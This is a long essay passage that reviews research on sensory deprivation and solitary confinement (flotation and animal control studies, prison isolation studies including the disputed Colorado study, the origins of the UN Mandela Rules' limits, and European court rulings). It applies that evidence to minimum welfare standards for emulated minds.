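Flotation can also produce stranger experiences. *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST*, published in May 2026, describes seven people who perceived light, in some cases a glowing envelope around the body. All seven meditated at least once a month. Meditation may have made them better at noticing such light, or they may have hoped to see it.

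### Holding stimulation equal

Everyone in these trials could leave, so the trials cannot show how much control matters. Testing that requires two groups that receive the same things at the same times, with only one group controlling the timing. Researchers do this with "yoked" pairs of animals. Whenever the first animal presses a lever and gets food, its partner gets food too, regardless of what the partner is doing.

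In *Control of Their Environment Reduces Emotionality in Rats*, Joffe, Rawson and Mulick (1973) raised some rats that could press levers for food, water and changes in the lighting, and others that received the same things but could not control them. The researchers then put each rat in an unfamiliar open space, where frightened rats tend to freeze and defecate. The rats raised with control explored more and defecated less.

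In *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) tested the effects of control on infant rhesus monkeys living in small groups of their own age. Some groups could operate devices that delivered food, water and treats, while yoked groups got the same deliveries without controlling them. Later, the monkeys with control got used to a frightening mechanical toy faster and explored a new playroom more. They also coped more actively during some of their separations from their companions.

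Neither result depended on the animals guessing what the researchers hoped to see, so Orne's objection has little force here. The experiments show that two animals with identical inputs can turn out differently, which is another reason not to judge an emulation's treatment by its inputs alone. But the animals were young and had plenty of stimulation, and the monkeys had company, so the experiments don't show that control makes deprivation harmless or that an adult who loses control suffers in the same way.

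### From an hour to a fortnight

The flotation trials don't show that a human emulation can safely be left without input for two weeks, because their longest sessions lasted two hours. By comparison, fifteen days of solitary confinement at 22 hours a day come to 330 hours alone. Dark-room studies narrow the gap somewhat, since Feinstein and colleagues say that sessions of up to 24 hours have generally shown few ill effects. For longer periods, the best evidence comes from the older experiments, and it is much less reassuring.

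The Army study is the most direct answer to the operator. Its soldiers had consented, could leave and knew when the isolation would end, though they lacked the pleasant expectations of a floater or someone who answered the intercom. Many still asked to leave early. Consent and an exit probably make isolation easier to bear, but they did not make four days of it pleasant. The trials support a narrower claim, that an hour or so of low input does little harm to most screened adults who want it, which is a reason for a floor to allow short, voluntary sessions.

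Participants in laboratory studies have usually consented, can stop the session and know when it will end, but an operator could easily give an emulation one of these conditions without the others. Consent at the start shows only that someone was willing before they knew what the experience would be like. Fifteen of the people Feinstein and colleagues scheduled never turned up, so the most apprehensive may have ruled themselves out even after agreeing to take part. With a human emulation, the consent might have come from the original person, years before the run.

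Being able to stop protects people who change their minds partway through. Feinstein and colleagues credit control with making people feel safe, which suggests that it can help even those who never use it. The protection is incomplete, because a frightened person may stay, as the woman who had the panic attack did. An emulation would also need a working way to ask to stop, and someone or something to act on the request.

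Knowing when the reduced stimulation will end is the least tested of these factors, and none of the flotation trials varied it. Orne observed that volunteers hallucinated two thirds of the way through sessions of very different lengths, which they could hardly have done without some idea of how long they had left. This suggests that a known end shapes the experience, but not that it always makes the experience easier.

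Most of these safeguards are unavailable to emulated animals. A mouse cannot agree to a session in the dark or understand that it will end in an hour. Its operator can still give it something to control, such as a lever that turns on the light, and the rat and monkey experiments give some reason to think this would help.

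## What studies of solitary confinement show, and what is disputed

Prisoners in solitary confinement rarely choose it, cannot leave when they like and often do not know when it will end. Most evidence about long isolation comes from prisons, because prisoners are the only large group of people isolated for months or years. This evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence in one important way, because researchers cannot ethically isolate randomly chosen prisoners for a year and have had to study whomever prison staff chose to isolate.

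### Interviews with isolated prisoners

In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described symptoms he had seen in a small group of prisoners in solitary confinement. Other clinicians reported similar symptoms, which became known as "SHU syndrome", after the security housing units in which some American prisons isolate people. They include anxiety, depression, anger, confused thinking, oversensitivity to noise and sometimes psychosis. According to a review by Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), *Shedding Light on "the Hole"*, Grassian reported harm in prisoners with and without an earlier diagnosis, but also observed that the harm could fade with time.

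The psychologist Craig Haney interviewed prisoners at Pelican Bay, a California prison with a large isolation unit, and later interviewed others in many other states. He testified to the US Senate that he had assessed about 1,000 isolated prisoners, most of whom had spent years or decades alone. He told PBS that he tries to interview a representative sample when he can, but that he has often needed a lawsuit and a court order to get in.

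Haney (2018), in *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement*, calls the research findings since the early nineteenth century "strikingly consistent". This consistency is less persuasive because many of the studies interviewed only isolated prisoners, so they cannot show whether isolation made the prisoners ill or whether staff isolated them because they were already ill and hard to manage. Staff certainly do isolate some prisoners for that reason. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, pooled five studies of 27,455 prisoners and found that those with a mental disorder had 23% higher odds of being punished with isolation.

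In *Social Psychology of Isolation*, Haney (2009) admits there is no "single perfect study", but argues that the same pattern appears in personal accounts, descriptive studies and systematic research. The interviews are good evidence that some isolated prisoners suffer severely, but they can't show how many would have suffered without isolation.

### Comparing them with other prisoners

Peter Suedfeld, who defended reduced stimulation in the laboratory, also studied it in prisons. In 1982 he and his colleagues found that isolated prisoners were no more depressed, anxious or hostile than other prisoners. But those who had spent longer in isolation were more hostile, and the way staff treated them may have troubled them as much as being alone. Luigi and colleagues rate this evidence as low quality because the prisoners reported their own symptoms and the researchers did not adjust for differences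 between the groups.

In Canada, Zinger and Wichmann followed prisoners for up to two months. The isolated prisoners scored higher for depression and anxiety than the others, but they improved over time, and anxiety fell about as much in both groups. Critics objected that the study was small and short, and that many prisoners had refused to take part or had dropped out.

For up to three months, Andersen and colleagues followed Danish prisoners who were awaiting trial. The isolated prisoners stayed depressed and anxious, while the others improved. If people normally recover from the shock of arrest, failing to recover is also a harm, and a study of the isolated group alone could have missed it. But some isolated prisoners left the study before it ended, and neither the Danish nor the Canadian researchers matched their groups or controlled for other differences.

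Other comparisons are smaller still. In an American federal penitentiary, Miller interviewed ten prisoners in disciplinary isolation, ten in administrative segregation and ten in the general population. Those in disciplinary isolation reported the most distress. With groups of ten, one or two very distressed people can greatly change the average.

### Self-harm and death in the records

Official records cover far more people than interviews do, and they don't depend on prisoners admitting to weakness. Kaba and colleagues (2014) used the records of 134,188 people in New York City's jails, in a study that Giguère and colleagues rate as high quality. Disciplinary isolation was the strongest predictor of self-harm and was associated with about ten times the odds (10.15, 95% confidence interval 8.53 to 12.08). The strongest predictor of potentially fatal self-harm was isolation combined with severe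 mental illness, again with nearly ten times the odds. Luigi and colleagues give a lower ratio of 6.89, apparently for the same study, after controlling for age, mental health history and other factors.

These records don't show why people hurt themselves. Some may have done it to get out of the cell. If so, their self-harm would be a poor measure of mental illness, but it would still show how badly they wanted to leave. Others may have had a history of self-harm and of behaviour that staff punish.

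Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release*, linked prison and death records for 229,274 people released in North Carolina between 2000 and 2015. About a third of the prison terms included time in isolation. In the first year after release, people who had spent any time in isolation were 24% more likely to die than people who had not. They were 78% more likely to die by suicide and 54% more likely to be murdered. They were also more than twice as likely to die of an opioid overdose in the first two weeks, but the difference over the whole year could be due to chance.

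These figures are adjusted for age, sex, race, earlier prison terms, time served, drug and violence convictions, and mental health treatment. Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues could not adjust for psychiatric diagnoses or the reason for each isolation, because the records lacked both. The murder result suggests that these gaps matter. Luigi and colleagues propose that isolation might make people more hostile and so more likely to get into fatal fights. But prisoners with dangerous enemies are probably more likely both to be isolated and to be murdered after release, even if isolation has no effect on them. The suicide result is harder to explain this way, though it rests on only 57 suicides among people who had been isolated.

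Wildeman and Andersen found a similar pattern among 13,776 former prisoners in Denmark. Those who had been in solitary confinement were 2.34 times as likely as the others to die of unnatural causes within five years of release. Luigi and colleagues graded this study lower than the American one, partly because it did not control for mental health.

Another Danish study has a better comparison group. It compared 4,120 prisoners punished with isolation to 12,483 given other punishments, such as fines or warnings. The isolated prisoners were more likely to receive mental health care within three years. Everyone in both groups had broken a rule, so rule-breaking alone cannot explain the difference, though the isolated prisoners had probably broken more serious rules.

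### The Colorado study

The most disputed study is *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010), conducted in Colorado between 2007 and 2010. The state held about 5% of its prisoners in administrative segregation, alone in a cell for around 23 hours a day, for two years on average. They could earn a television and more family visits through good behaviour. The researchers tested whether segregation harmed prisoners, and expected to find that it did.

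The researchers recruited 270 men, most of them around the time of the hearings that decided whether to isolate them. Two groups, 64 men with a mental illness and 63 without, went to isolation cells at the Colorado State Penitentiary. Two comparison groups, also divided by mental illness, consisted mainly of men whom the hearings had sent back to the general population. A fifth group consisted of severely mentally ill men with disciplinary records in a psychiatric prison. About every three months for a year, a researcher gave each man questionnaires and short tests covering anxiety, depression, psychosis, hostility, thinking and other areas.

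The isolated men had more symptoms than the general public from the start, but so did most of the comparison groups. Average scores improved between the first and second tests, both in isolation and outside it, and then changed little. Mentally ill men in isolation did not deteriorate faster than healthy ones. Only withdrawal got worse, and it did so among healthy men in both settings. A journal version, *A longitudinal study of administrative segregation*, appeared in 2013.

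The report's best-known figures are that 7% of the men got worse and 20% improved. These apparently describe the isolated men, since the figures for all five groups together are 8% and 24%. O'Keefe and colleagues counted a man as worse if his scores changed much more than the average man's on one measure, or by a smaller margin on three. If isolation had harmed everyone equally, they would have counted nobody as worse. The average scores are better evidence than these percentages that most men did not decline.

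O'Keefe and colleagues think the most likely reason for the early improvement is that they first tested the men during a crisis, which then passed. By the first test, 43% of the men had spent time in segregation, for an average of 18 days. Those on their way to the penitentiary then waited in punishment cells, typically for another three months. If many men were near their worst at the first test, it was a poor baseline, because further harm would have shown up only if it outweighed their recovery.

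### The objections and the replies

Grassian, whose 1983 paper helped start the field, attacked the study as soon as it appeared. *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study* (Grassian, 2010) argues that the study used questionnaires validated on students and outpatients, who have less reason than prisoners to hide their symptoms. Other prisoners may exploit a prisoner's weakness, and a parole board may hold it against him. The researchers also told the men that the study was about how they were adjusting to prison.

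Maureen O'Keefe, who led the study, answered her critics in 2017 in *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study*. She points out that the men reported far more distress than the general public does, so they were evidently willing to admit to some, and that their answers were consistent within and between tests. She adds that interviews, which her critics prefer, rely just as much on what prisoners say about themselves and give the interviewer more chance to influence the answers. This is a good answer to the claim that the questionnaires were worthless, but it does not rule out that the men hid some of their distress, or that they hid more of it as the year went on.

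Grassian's stronger objection is that the researchers ignored a gap in the prison's own records of psychiatric emergencies. The prison recorded 37 emergencies among 59 mentally ill men in isolation and three among 33 mentally ill men in the general population. He calculates that chance would produce such a gap about once in 5,000 times.

O'Keefe replies that her team counted too much as a crisis, including past hallucinations that a man now denied. One man with a long history of self-harm had many of the episodes. She adds that about twice as many men had a crisis in the psychiatric prison as among the mentally ill in isolation, and that nobody would conclude from this that the psychiatric prison was twice as harmful.

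O'Keefe is right about the repeated episodes, because Grassian's calculation seems to treat each one as independent. The difference is less striking when people are counted instead of episodes. Luigi and colleagues report that ten mentally ill men in isolation (20%) had thoughts or acts of self-harm, compared with two (8%) in the general prison population. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain the gap. O'Keefe's comparison with the psychiatric prison is less convincing, since that prison takes the sickest men. She concedes that her team should have checked the crises against the questionnaires. If men in crisis had reported feeling fine, Grassian's first objection would be much stronger.

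Critics also argue that the groups did not stay separate. Some men left isolation during the year, and some of the comparison group spent time in it, which would tend to make the groups look more alike than they should. *The Effects of Solitary Confinement*, a commentary on the study, discusses this contamination and whether isolation had harmed the men before the study began. O'Keefe accepts that the groups were not pure but says that no better selection was feasible without random assignment.

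Some opponents of solitary confinement did not reject the study. Jamie Fellner of Human Rights Watch sat on its advisory board, and Human Rights Watch (2011) published a commentary by a long-standing critic of "supermax" prisons who was "not as dismayed" by the results as others were. O'Keefe and colleagues warned against applying the results to harsher prisons, to women or to people who cannot read. They also wrote that tests three months apart could miss short episodes of illness, even severe ones. An inspector who checked on an isolated emulation only with occasional questionnaires could also miss such episodes.

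The Colorado results are good evidence against the claim that a year of isolation makes most prisoners steadily worse, at least when they have a television, some visits and access to mental health staff. They are much weaker evidence that isolation did no harm. Mentally ill men in isolation were somewhat less likely to get worse than those in the general population, but they were also less likely to improve, and O'Keefe and colleagues call the lower chance of improvement a cause for concern.

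### Two attempts to add it all up

Morgan and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of administrative segregation and found small to moderate harm, which they concluded was no greater than the harm of imprisonment in general. Giguère and colleagues report that isolated prisoners in this paper scored 0.39 standard deviations worse on anxiety and 0.61 worse on general health, with no clear effect on mood, psychosis, thinking or self-harm. But Luigi and colleagues say the same paper did find an effect on mood. The Morgan paper's title refers to "syntheses", so the two reviews may be describing different analyses.

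Luigi and colleagues included every type of solitary confinement, but only studies that compared isolated prisoners with others. They could pool five studies of psychological symptoms, with 4,517 people in total. Isolated prisoners scored worse by 0.45 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61), so the average isolated prisoner would be worse off than about two thirds of the comparison group. The differences were 0.41 for mood, 0.35 for psychotic symptoms and 0.38 for hostility. When they pooled the American and Danish studies of deaths, the increase was no longer statistically significant, because the two results differed a good deal.

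The two reviews differ less in their estimates of the harm than in their interpretation of it. Much of the difference comes from how they used the Colorado study, which supplied between 48% and 67% of Morgan and colleagues' effect sizes for psychological symptoms. Haney, and the researchers Sharon Shalev and Monica Lloyd, criticised them for relying too heavily on it. Luigi and colleagues gave it the same weight as other studies and used only its first three months of follow-up, when most of the comparison men had returned to the general population and the men assigned to isolation were still in isolation. This reduces the contamination problem but discards most of the year-long follow-up that made the study valuable.

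Luigi and colleagues' figure of 0.45 may be too high. A standard test found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies which found no harm may have stayed unpublished. They answer that it would take 820 such studies to overturn the result, but this shows only that the effect is unlikely to be zero, not that it is as large as 0.45. Another bias would make the harm look smaller than it is, because most of the studies could not count prisoners who became so ill that staff moved them out of isolation.

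Morgan and colleagues' comparison with imprisonment is also less reassuring than it seems. If their effect comes from comparing isolated prisoners with other prisoners, then isolated prisoners suffer the harm of isolation on top of the harm of prison, even if isolation does no more damage than prison itself.

Newer work has not settled the matter. Giguère and colleagues found six studies of the effects of disciplinary isolation, but the studies differed too much to pool. Stephenson, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment*, write that high-quality evidence on solitary confinement and self-harm is still limited. Their own study is a pilot with 149 men in an English remand prison, intended mainly to estimate the size of effects.

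### Isolation and the rest of prison

Zubek's laboratory tried to separate the effects of lost company from those of confinement and lost stimulation, but no prison study has done so. A prisoner who goes into isolation loses company and usually also classes, work, exercise and most visits. Mental health care may shrink to a short talk through the cell door. Some cells have no daylight, and some have an electric light that the prisoner cannot turn off. Lawsuits have exposed beatings and excessive use of restraints in some isolation units. Even at the Colorado penitentiary, staff used force about seven times a month.

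The reason for the isolation also seems to matter. In a survey of Louisiana prisons, Cloud and colleagues (2023) found that the odds of self-harm were about twice as high among prisoners in disciplinary isolation as among those isolated for management reasons or their own protection. Isolation alone can't explain this gap, which could come from the punishment, harsher conditions or differences between the prisoners.

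The general prison population is also not a neutral comparison group. Some prisoners fear the people they live with and may feel safer alone. In Colorado, men who felt safer in segregation showed more improvement in anxiety, though they also became more hostile. A study that compares isolation with a violent prison wing will find less harm than one that compares it with a decent life among other people.

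This makes it hard to predict how isolation would affect an emulation. No guard would hit it, and it would have no dangerous neighbours to escape, so some of the harm in these studies might not occur. But it might have even less company and stimulation than an isolated prisoner.

### What is agreed and what is not

Nobody in this dispute denies that isolation badly harms some prisoners. O'Keefe says she does not endorse prolonged, indefinite segregation. Her team recommended screening prisoners before isolating them, checking on them often, and moving anyone who deteriorates out of isolation.

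Researchers also broadly agree that earlier mental illness matters, but not on exactly how. It makes prisoners more likely to be isolated, and in New York it was associated with the most dangerous self-harm. In another American study, mentally ill prisoners in disciplinary isolation were more distressed than healthy ones by a very large margin, 1.16 standard deviations, though some of that gap probably existed before they were isolated. Isolation also harms healthy prisoners. When Luigi and colleagues left out a study whose participants were all mentally ill, their estimate of the harm rose from 0.45 to 0.51.

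Researchers still dispute how large the average harm is and how long it takes to appear. The psychiatrist Terry Kupers wrote in 2008 that more than three months of isolation causes lasting emotional damage in almost all prisoners, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the Colorado results. Luigi and colleagues could not look for a threshold because too few studies recorded how long people had been isolated. In Louisiana, each additional 90 days in disciplinary isolation raised the odds of later self-harm by only 3%.

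North Carolina's records offer the most direct test of a limit of about two weeks, like the 15 days in the Nelson Mandela Rules. People who had spent up to 14 days in isolation were 17% more likely to die within a year of release than people who had never been isolated, and those who had spent longer were 34% more likely. The increases for suicide were nearly the same, at 72% and 81%. The risk may grow with time, but these figures don't suggest that isolation is safe for two weeks and then becomes dangerous.

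It is also unclear how long the damage lasts. Grassian thought that symptoms could fade, and Luigi and colleagues suggest that psychotic experiences may not persist long after isolation ends. Yet in Denmark the differences in deaths and mental health care persisted for years, and recently released American prisoners who had been in solitary confinement had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had not. Isolation may have caused these problems, or the people whom staff isolated may already have had more problems. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people before isolation and years after it, which none of these studies did.

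## How the 22-hour and 15-day limits were chosen

United Nations prison rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and ban it for more than 15 days in a row. The 22-hour figure came from a description of what prisons already did. The 15-day limit came from one official's reading of the research, though no study has found a day on which isolation becomes dangerous.

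### Twenty-two hours

The 22-hour figure in the UN rules goes back to *The Istanbul Statement on the Use and Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2007). Twenty-four experts, many of them doctors and psychologists who worked with torture victims, adopted it at a conference on psychological trauma. They defined solitary confinement as physical isolation in a cell for 22 to 24 hours a day, and added that many countries let isolated prisoners out to exercise alone for one hour.

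The 22-hour limit probably reflects the UN's older prison rules, from the 1950s, which already called for at least an hour of outdoor exercise a day. A prison that provided only that hour would keep people in their cells for 23 hours, one hour over the limit. The experts cited no study that compared 22 hours with 20 or 18. Such a study was unlikely to exist, because prison research mostly compares isolated prisoners with other prisoners.

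Other organisations use slightly different thresholds. The World Medical Association's statement (WMA, 2014, revised 2019) uses "upwards of 22 hours a day", while WHO's *Solitary confinement as a prison health issue* gives a range of 22.5 to 24 hours.

The Istanbul Statement sets no limit in days. It says that harm can begin after only a few days and that the risk rises with each further day, which provides no obvious cutoff for a rule. It calls for a ban on isolation of any length for children, for mentally ill prisoners, and for people isolated solely because they are on death row or serving life. It also warns that isolating people in small groups can sometimes have similar effects, which a rule that counts only hours spent alone would miss.

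### Fifteen days, and fourteen

Juan Méndez proposed the 15-day limit in August 2011, when he was the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, an independent expert who reports to the organisation. *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (Méndez, 2011) adopted the Istanbul range of hours and called solitary confinement "prolonged" once it exceeded 15 days. Méndez acknowledged "the arbitrary nature of the effort to establish a moment in time" at which a harmful practice becomes unacceptable. He chose 15 days because, according to the literature he had surveyed, some of the psychological harm can become irreversible at that point, but the only work he cited for this was a 2003 article by the psychologist Craig Haney.

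The rest of Méndez's report does little to support the 15-day limit. He writes that research on lasting effects is lacking and that acute effects generally recede after isolation ends. The only figure in days he gives for lasting change is seven, from a study which found that a decline in brain activity was reversible for up to a week but might not be after longer deprivation.

Other evidence is not much more precise. The two-week experiments at Manitoba suggest slow recovery rather than permanent damage, and the death records from North Carolina show no sudden change at two weeks. Fifteen days is a reasonable guess at when lasting harm becomes a serious risk, but nobody has measured a threshold there.

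Three months later, the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, which inspects prisons for the Council of Europe, recommended in *Solitary confinement of prisoners* (2011) that isolation as a punishment last no more than 14 days for a given offence, "and preferably lower". The committee argued from proportionality, the principle that a punishment should not be harsher than the offence warrants, and noted that many European countries were already lowering their maximums. It did not identify any change in prisoners on the fifteenth day. The convenience of two weeks as a round period may explain the near agreement with Méndez better than the evidence does.

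The committee's ceiling applies only to punishment. For administrative segregation, which can last for years, it asked instead for a full review after 24 hours, then at least one after the first month and one every three months after that. A prisoner whom staff consider dangerous could therefore spend far longer alone than one who has broken a rule. The two may live in identical cells, so the ceiling makes little sense as a limit on harm. A drafter who wants to protect emulations should apply the same maximum whatever the operator's reason for isolating them.

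### What the Mandela Rules ban

Government experts revised the UN's prison rules at four meetings between 2012 and 2015, in Vienna (twice), Buenos Aires and Cape Town. Méndez pressed governments to adopt the revised rules, including the 15-day definition. In an open letter quoted in UN News' *UN expert calls for adoption of minimum set of fundamental human rights*, he wrote that anything less than adoption "would send a negative signal".

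The UN General Assembly adopted both limits in Rule 44 of the *United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners* (2015), known as the Nelson Mandela Rules. The rule defines solitary confinement as "confinement of prisoners for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact", and prolonged solitary confinement as that lasting more than 15 consecutive days.

Rule 43 bans prolonged solitary confinement and indefinite solitary confinement, in which the prisoner does not know when it will end. It also bans putting a prisoner in a dark or constantly lit cell for any length of time, although the governments tolerated up to 15 days of solitary confinement. This is a precedent for a minimum level of sensory input that applies from the first day.

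Rule 45 allows shorter isolation only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and for as short a time as possible. A competent authority must approve it, and it must be open to independent review. A court may not make it part of a sentence. Méndez had wanted to abolish solitary confinement as a punishment, but the Rules allow it for up to 15 days.

The exemptions are also narrower than he had asked for. He wanted to protect everyone with a mental disability from isolation of any length. Under Rule 45, prisons should not isolate people with mental or physical disabilities "when their conditions would be exacerbated", so somebody has to predict whether isolation will worsen a particular prisoner's condition. For women and children, the rule refers to older UN standards, which exempt all juveniles but only those women who are pregnant, breastfeeding or in prison with infants.

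Read literally, Rule 44 applies only when a prisoner both spends at least 22 hours a day in a cell and lacks meaningful human contact. A prison could also avoid the definition by leaving a prisoner alone in an empty yard for three hours a day, which would reduce the time in the cell to 21 hours without giving the prisoner anyone to talk to. An emulation may have no cell, so an operator could argue that it isn't confined. For emulations, a drafter would do better to leave out confinement and count only contact.

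The UN General Assembly stressed the Rules' "non-binding nature" when it adopted them, and it allowed countries to adapt them to their own laws. Some of what the Rules prohibit may still be illegal under treaties that ban torture and inhuman treatment, since Méndez argued that isolation beyond 15 days amounts to one or the other. But exceeding 15 days does not by itself break a treaty. A court would have to decide whether the treatment was bad enough to count as either.

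### Two hours of company

The revised European Prison Rules of 2020 require prisons to offer at least two hours of meaningful human contact a day to prisoners they separate from others for security or safety. This corresponds to the 22-hour figure in the UN definition, but the UN figure is used to limit how long a prison may isolate someone, while the European rule requires the prison to provide contact every day. Two hours in an empty yard would not satisfy it. The European rule is a closer model for an emulation's minimum, since an emulation has company only if someone arranges it.

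The European rules set no common maximum number of days for solitary confinement as a punishment and leave the limit to national law, although the committee against torture had suggested a maximum of 14 days nine years earlier. The Council of Europe's *European Prison Rules Commentary* (2020) explains that the revision was meant to bring the rules into line with the committee's standards and the Mandela Rules, among others, but the revision adopted neither one's limit on days. The European rules are also recommendations, though the European Court of Human Rights regularly refers to them.

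### Fifteen days, again and again

A prison can get around a limit on consecutive days by giving prisoners short breaks. Méndez gives the example of Guantánamo Bay, where the maximum was 30 days of isolation, but UN experts found that staff had returned some detainees to isolation after very short breaks, over a period of up to 18 months. A prison could isolate someone for 343 days of the year without breaking a 15-day limit by letting him out for one day after every 15.

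The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture called for a ban on back-to-back punishments that add up to an uninterrupted period above the maximum. Under that ban, a prison could still exceed the maximum in total by leaving a day between punishments. *Essex paper 3* (Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre, 2017), which reports the views of experts who met to interpret the Mandela Rules, goes further. The experts read the UN ban as covering spells "in close succession" and held that moving a prisoner to another prison does not restart the count. Their reading fits the rule's purpose better than its wording, which says "consecutive", and they did not say how long a break has to be.

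The European Prison Rules require that a prisoner who has served the maximum time in solitary confinement and commits a new offence be given time to recover before another spell begins. This is sensible if the harm builds up, but it again leaves someone to judge when the prisoner has recovered, and the prison has a stake in that judgement.

New York's Humane Alternatives to Long-Term Solitary Confinement Act (HALT), which took effect in 2022, made a limit of 15 consecutive days binding on the state's prisons and jails. It also caps isolation, with some exceptions, at 20 days in any 60. Under this second cap, the prisoner in the example could spend at most 125 days of the year in isolation instead of 343. HALT counts more than 17 hours a day in a cell as isolation, rather than 22, which is further evidence that the hours threshold is partly a matter of convention.

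A cumulative limit needs a reliable record, which for a prisoner means a file that moves with him from one prison to the next. An emulation's record would have to be kept outside the emulated mind, so that an operator could not erase the days already counted by restoring an earlier saved state.

Making the limit law did not guarantee that prisons would follow it. In February 2025, New York prison officers began a strike that their union had not authorised. Many of them blamed HALT for violence in the prisons and wanted it repealed. The legislature had not voted to change the law, but the prison authorities suspended parts of it during the strike, which lasted about three weeks. The deal that ended the strike kept some requirements for out-of-cell programmes suspended for another 90 days.

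The episode shows that any duty to provide company depends on having someone available to provide it. Prisoners have to live through a staff shortage, but an emulation's operator can pause it. A minimum standard could therefore require a pause whenever company is unavailable, which would leave less reason for an emergency exception. Whether a long pause is itself harmful is a separate question.

### What a partly arbitrary number is good for

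Numerical limits are worth keeping even though the numbers are partly conventional. An inspector can check a limit of 15 days against a log, whereas a phrase such as "as short a time as possible" leaves the decision to the people who want the isolation to continue.

A shared limit also makes outliers easier to see. When the European committee announced its ceiling, the maximum was three days in Scotland, 30 in France and 56 in Ireland, according to Dunya News' *Solitary confinement a mental health risk*. Prisoners' tolerance for isolation presumably doesn't vary that much between these countries. A limit of 14 or 15 days may not be exactly right, but it is easier to defend than the 360 days that, Méndez reports, a Brazilian law allowed for a special disciplinary regime in an individual cell.

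People may mistake the maximum for a safe amount of isolation. The Mandela Rules also require a good reason for shorter periods, so a prison that isolates someone for ten days without one still breaks the rules. A minimum standard for emulations could likewise set a fixed maximum period for running with low input or alone, and require justification for any shorter period.

Drafters should also follow Méndez in stating why they chose a number and how unsure they are of it, so that later readers know what evidence would change it. They should also say when the number must be reviewed. The European Prison Rules require that they be updated regularly. The UN adopted its prison rules in 1955 but did not add a limit on solitary confinement until 2015.

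## How courts decide that isolation is unlawful

Some courts decide whether isolation is unlawful by weighing the facts of each case, while others set a fixed limit. In *Ramirez Sanchez v. France* (2006), the leading example of the first approach, the European Court of Human Rights accepted more than eight years of solitary confinement. In *Canadian Civil Liberties Association v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2019), the Court of Appeal for Ontario ruled out administrative segregation for more than 15 days in a row, whatever the reason. The Canadian ruling looks like the better model for emulated minds, because a minimum level of input and contact is also a fixed limit. But the European court also forbids complete sensory isolation combined with total social isolation in all circumstances, and that closely resembles an emulation in a low-input state.

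### The five techniques

The European ban grew partly out of interrogations in Northern Ireland. In 1971 the police there used five techniques to prepare 14 detained men for questioning. They made the men stand against a wall for hours, kept dark bags over their heads, played a continuous loud hissing noise, stopped them sleeping and gave them little to eat or drink. Officials sometimes called these "sensory deprivation" techniques. The bags deprived the men of sight, but the hiss was closer to the constant fan noise at McGill.

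Ireland brought a complaint against the United Kingdom to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before the European Court of Human Rights did. The Commission concluded in 1976 that the techniques amounted to torture. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the court decided that they were not torture but were inhuman and degrading treatment, because they had caused intense suffering and acute psychiatric disturbances. In 2018 it refused Ireland's request to revise the judgment.

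The judges assessed the five techniques together, and three of them (forced standing, hunger and lack of sleep) are cruel even without the other two, hooding and noise. The case therefore shows that sensory deprivation can be part of unlawful treatment, but not how much sensory deprivation would be unlawful on its own.

### Total isolation and everything short of it

Six months after that judgment, the Commission decided complaints about the isolation of Gudrun Ensslin, Andreas Baader and Jan-Carl Raspe, leaders of the West German militant group the Red Army Faction. It wrote that complete sensory and social isolation together "can no doubt ultimately destroy the personality", and that security needs can never justify it. It would judge less complete isolation by the conditions, their strictness and duration, their purpose and their effect on the prisoner.

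The court later adopted this distinction and slightly strengthened the ban. It dropped the words "no doubt ultimately" and ruled out security "or any other reason" as a justification for total isolation. Keeping someone away from other prisoners for security, discipline or protection is not inhuman in itself.

The Commission cited no experiment for its claim about the personality, and the claim goes beyond the laboratory findings. Volunteers in the Manitoba experiments recovered their motivation within about a week. But nobody has tested total isolation lasting months, and it would be wrong to do so.

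Total isolation almost never occurs in prison, because staff have to bring food. An emulation with no virtual body and nobody to talk to would literally meet the court's description. Yet an operator might escape the ban by adding one text channel or a daily greeting, since the court's wording requires both sensory and social isolation to be complete. In the Manitoba experiments, a week without patterned input impaired thinking even in people who had some contact with staff, which is a reason to close this gap. A drafter could do so by prohibiting complete isolation of either kind.

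### Eight years in France, less than three in Poland

Ilich Ramirez Sanchez, known as Carlos the Jackal, is serving a life sentence in France for three murders. The prison service isolated him from August 1994 to October 2002. His Paris cell measured 6.84 square metres, and he could walk for two hours a day in a walled triangular yard covered with wire mesh. He had books, newspapers and a television. A doctor visited twice a week and a priest once a month. One of his 58 lawyers, who later married him under Islamic law, visited him more than 640 times in less than five years.

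Twelve of the 17 judges at the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. They called the prisoner's isolation "partial and relative", thought his cell acceptable, and accepted that he might try to escape or recruit other prisoners. But the length of his isolation worried them, and they said that isolation cannot continue indefinitely and that the authorities must give more detailed and compelling reasons as time passes. The five dissenting judges noted that the most similar earlier case, from Denmark, had involved eleven and a half months of isolation, about an eighth as long as his.

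A more basic problem with the majority's reasoning is that it let the prisoner's dangerousness help decide whether his treatment was inhuman. Article 3 allows no exceptions, and the judges wrote that a prisoner's offence is irrelevant to it. But they listed "his character and the danger he poses" when explaining why his treatment was not severe enough to be inhuman. An operator could similarly argue that isolating an emulation isn't cruel because the experiment is valuable. To prevent this, a minimum standard has to define the forbidden state without mentioning the reasons for imposing it.

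Ramirez Sanchez did win on one point. Until 2003 French prisoners could not ask a court to review their isolation, and this lack of review breached their right to an effective remedy. According to the Committee of Ministers' *Resolution CM/ResDH(2010)162* (2010), he received 10,000 euros for costs and no damages.

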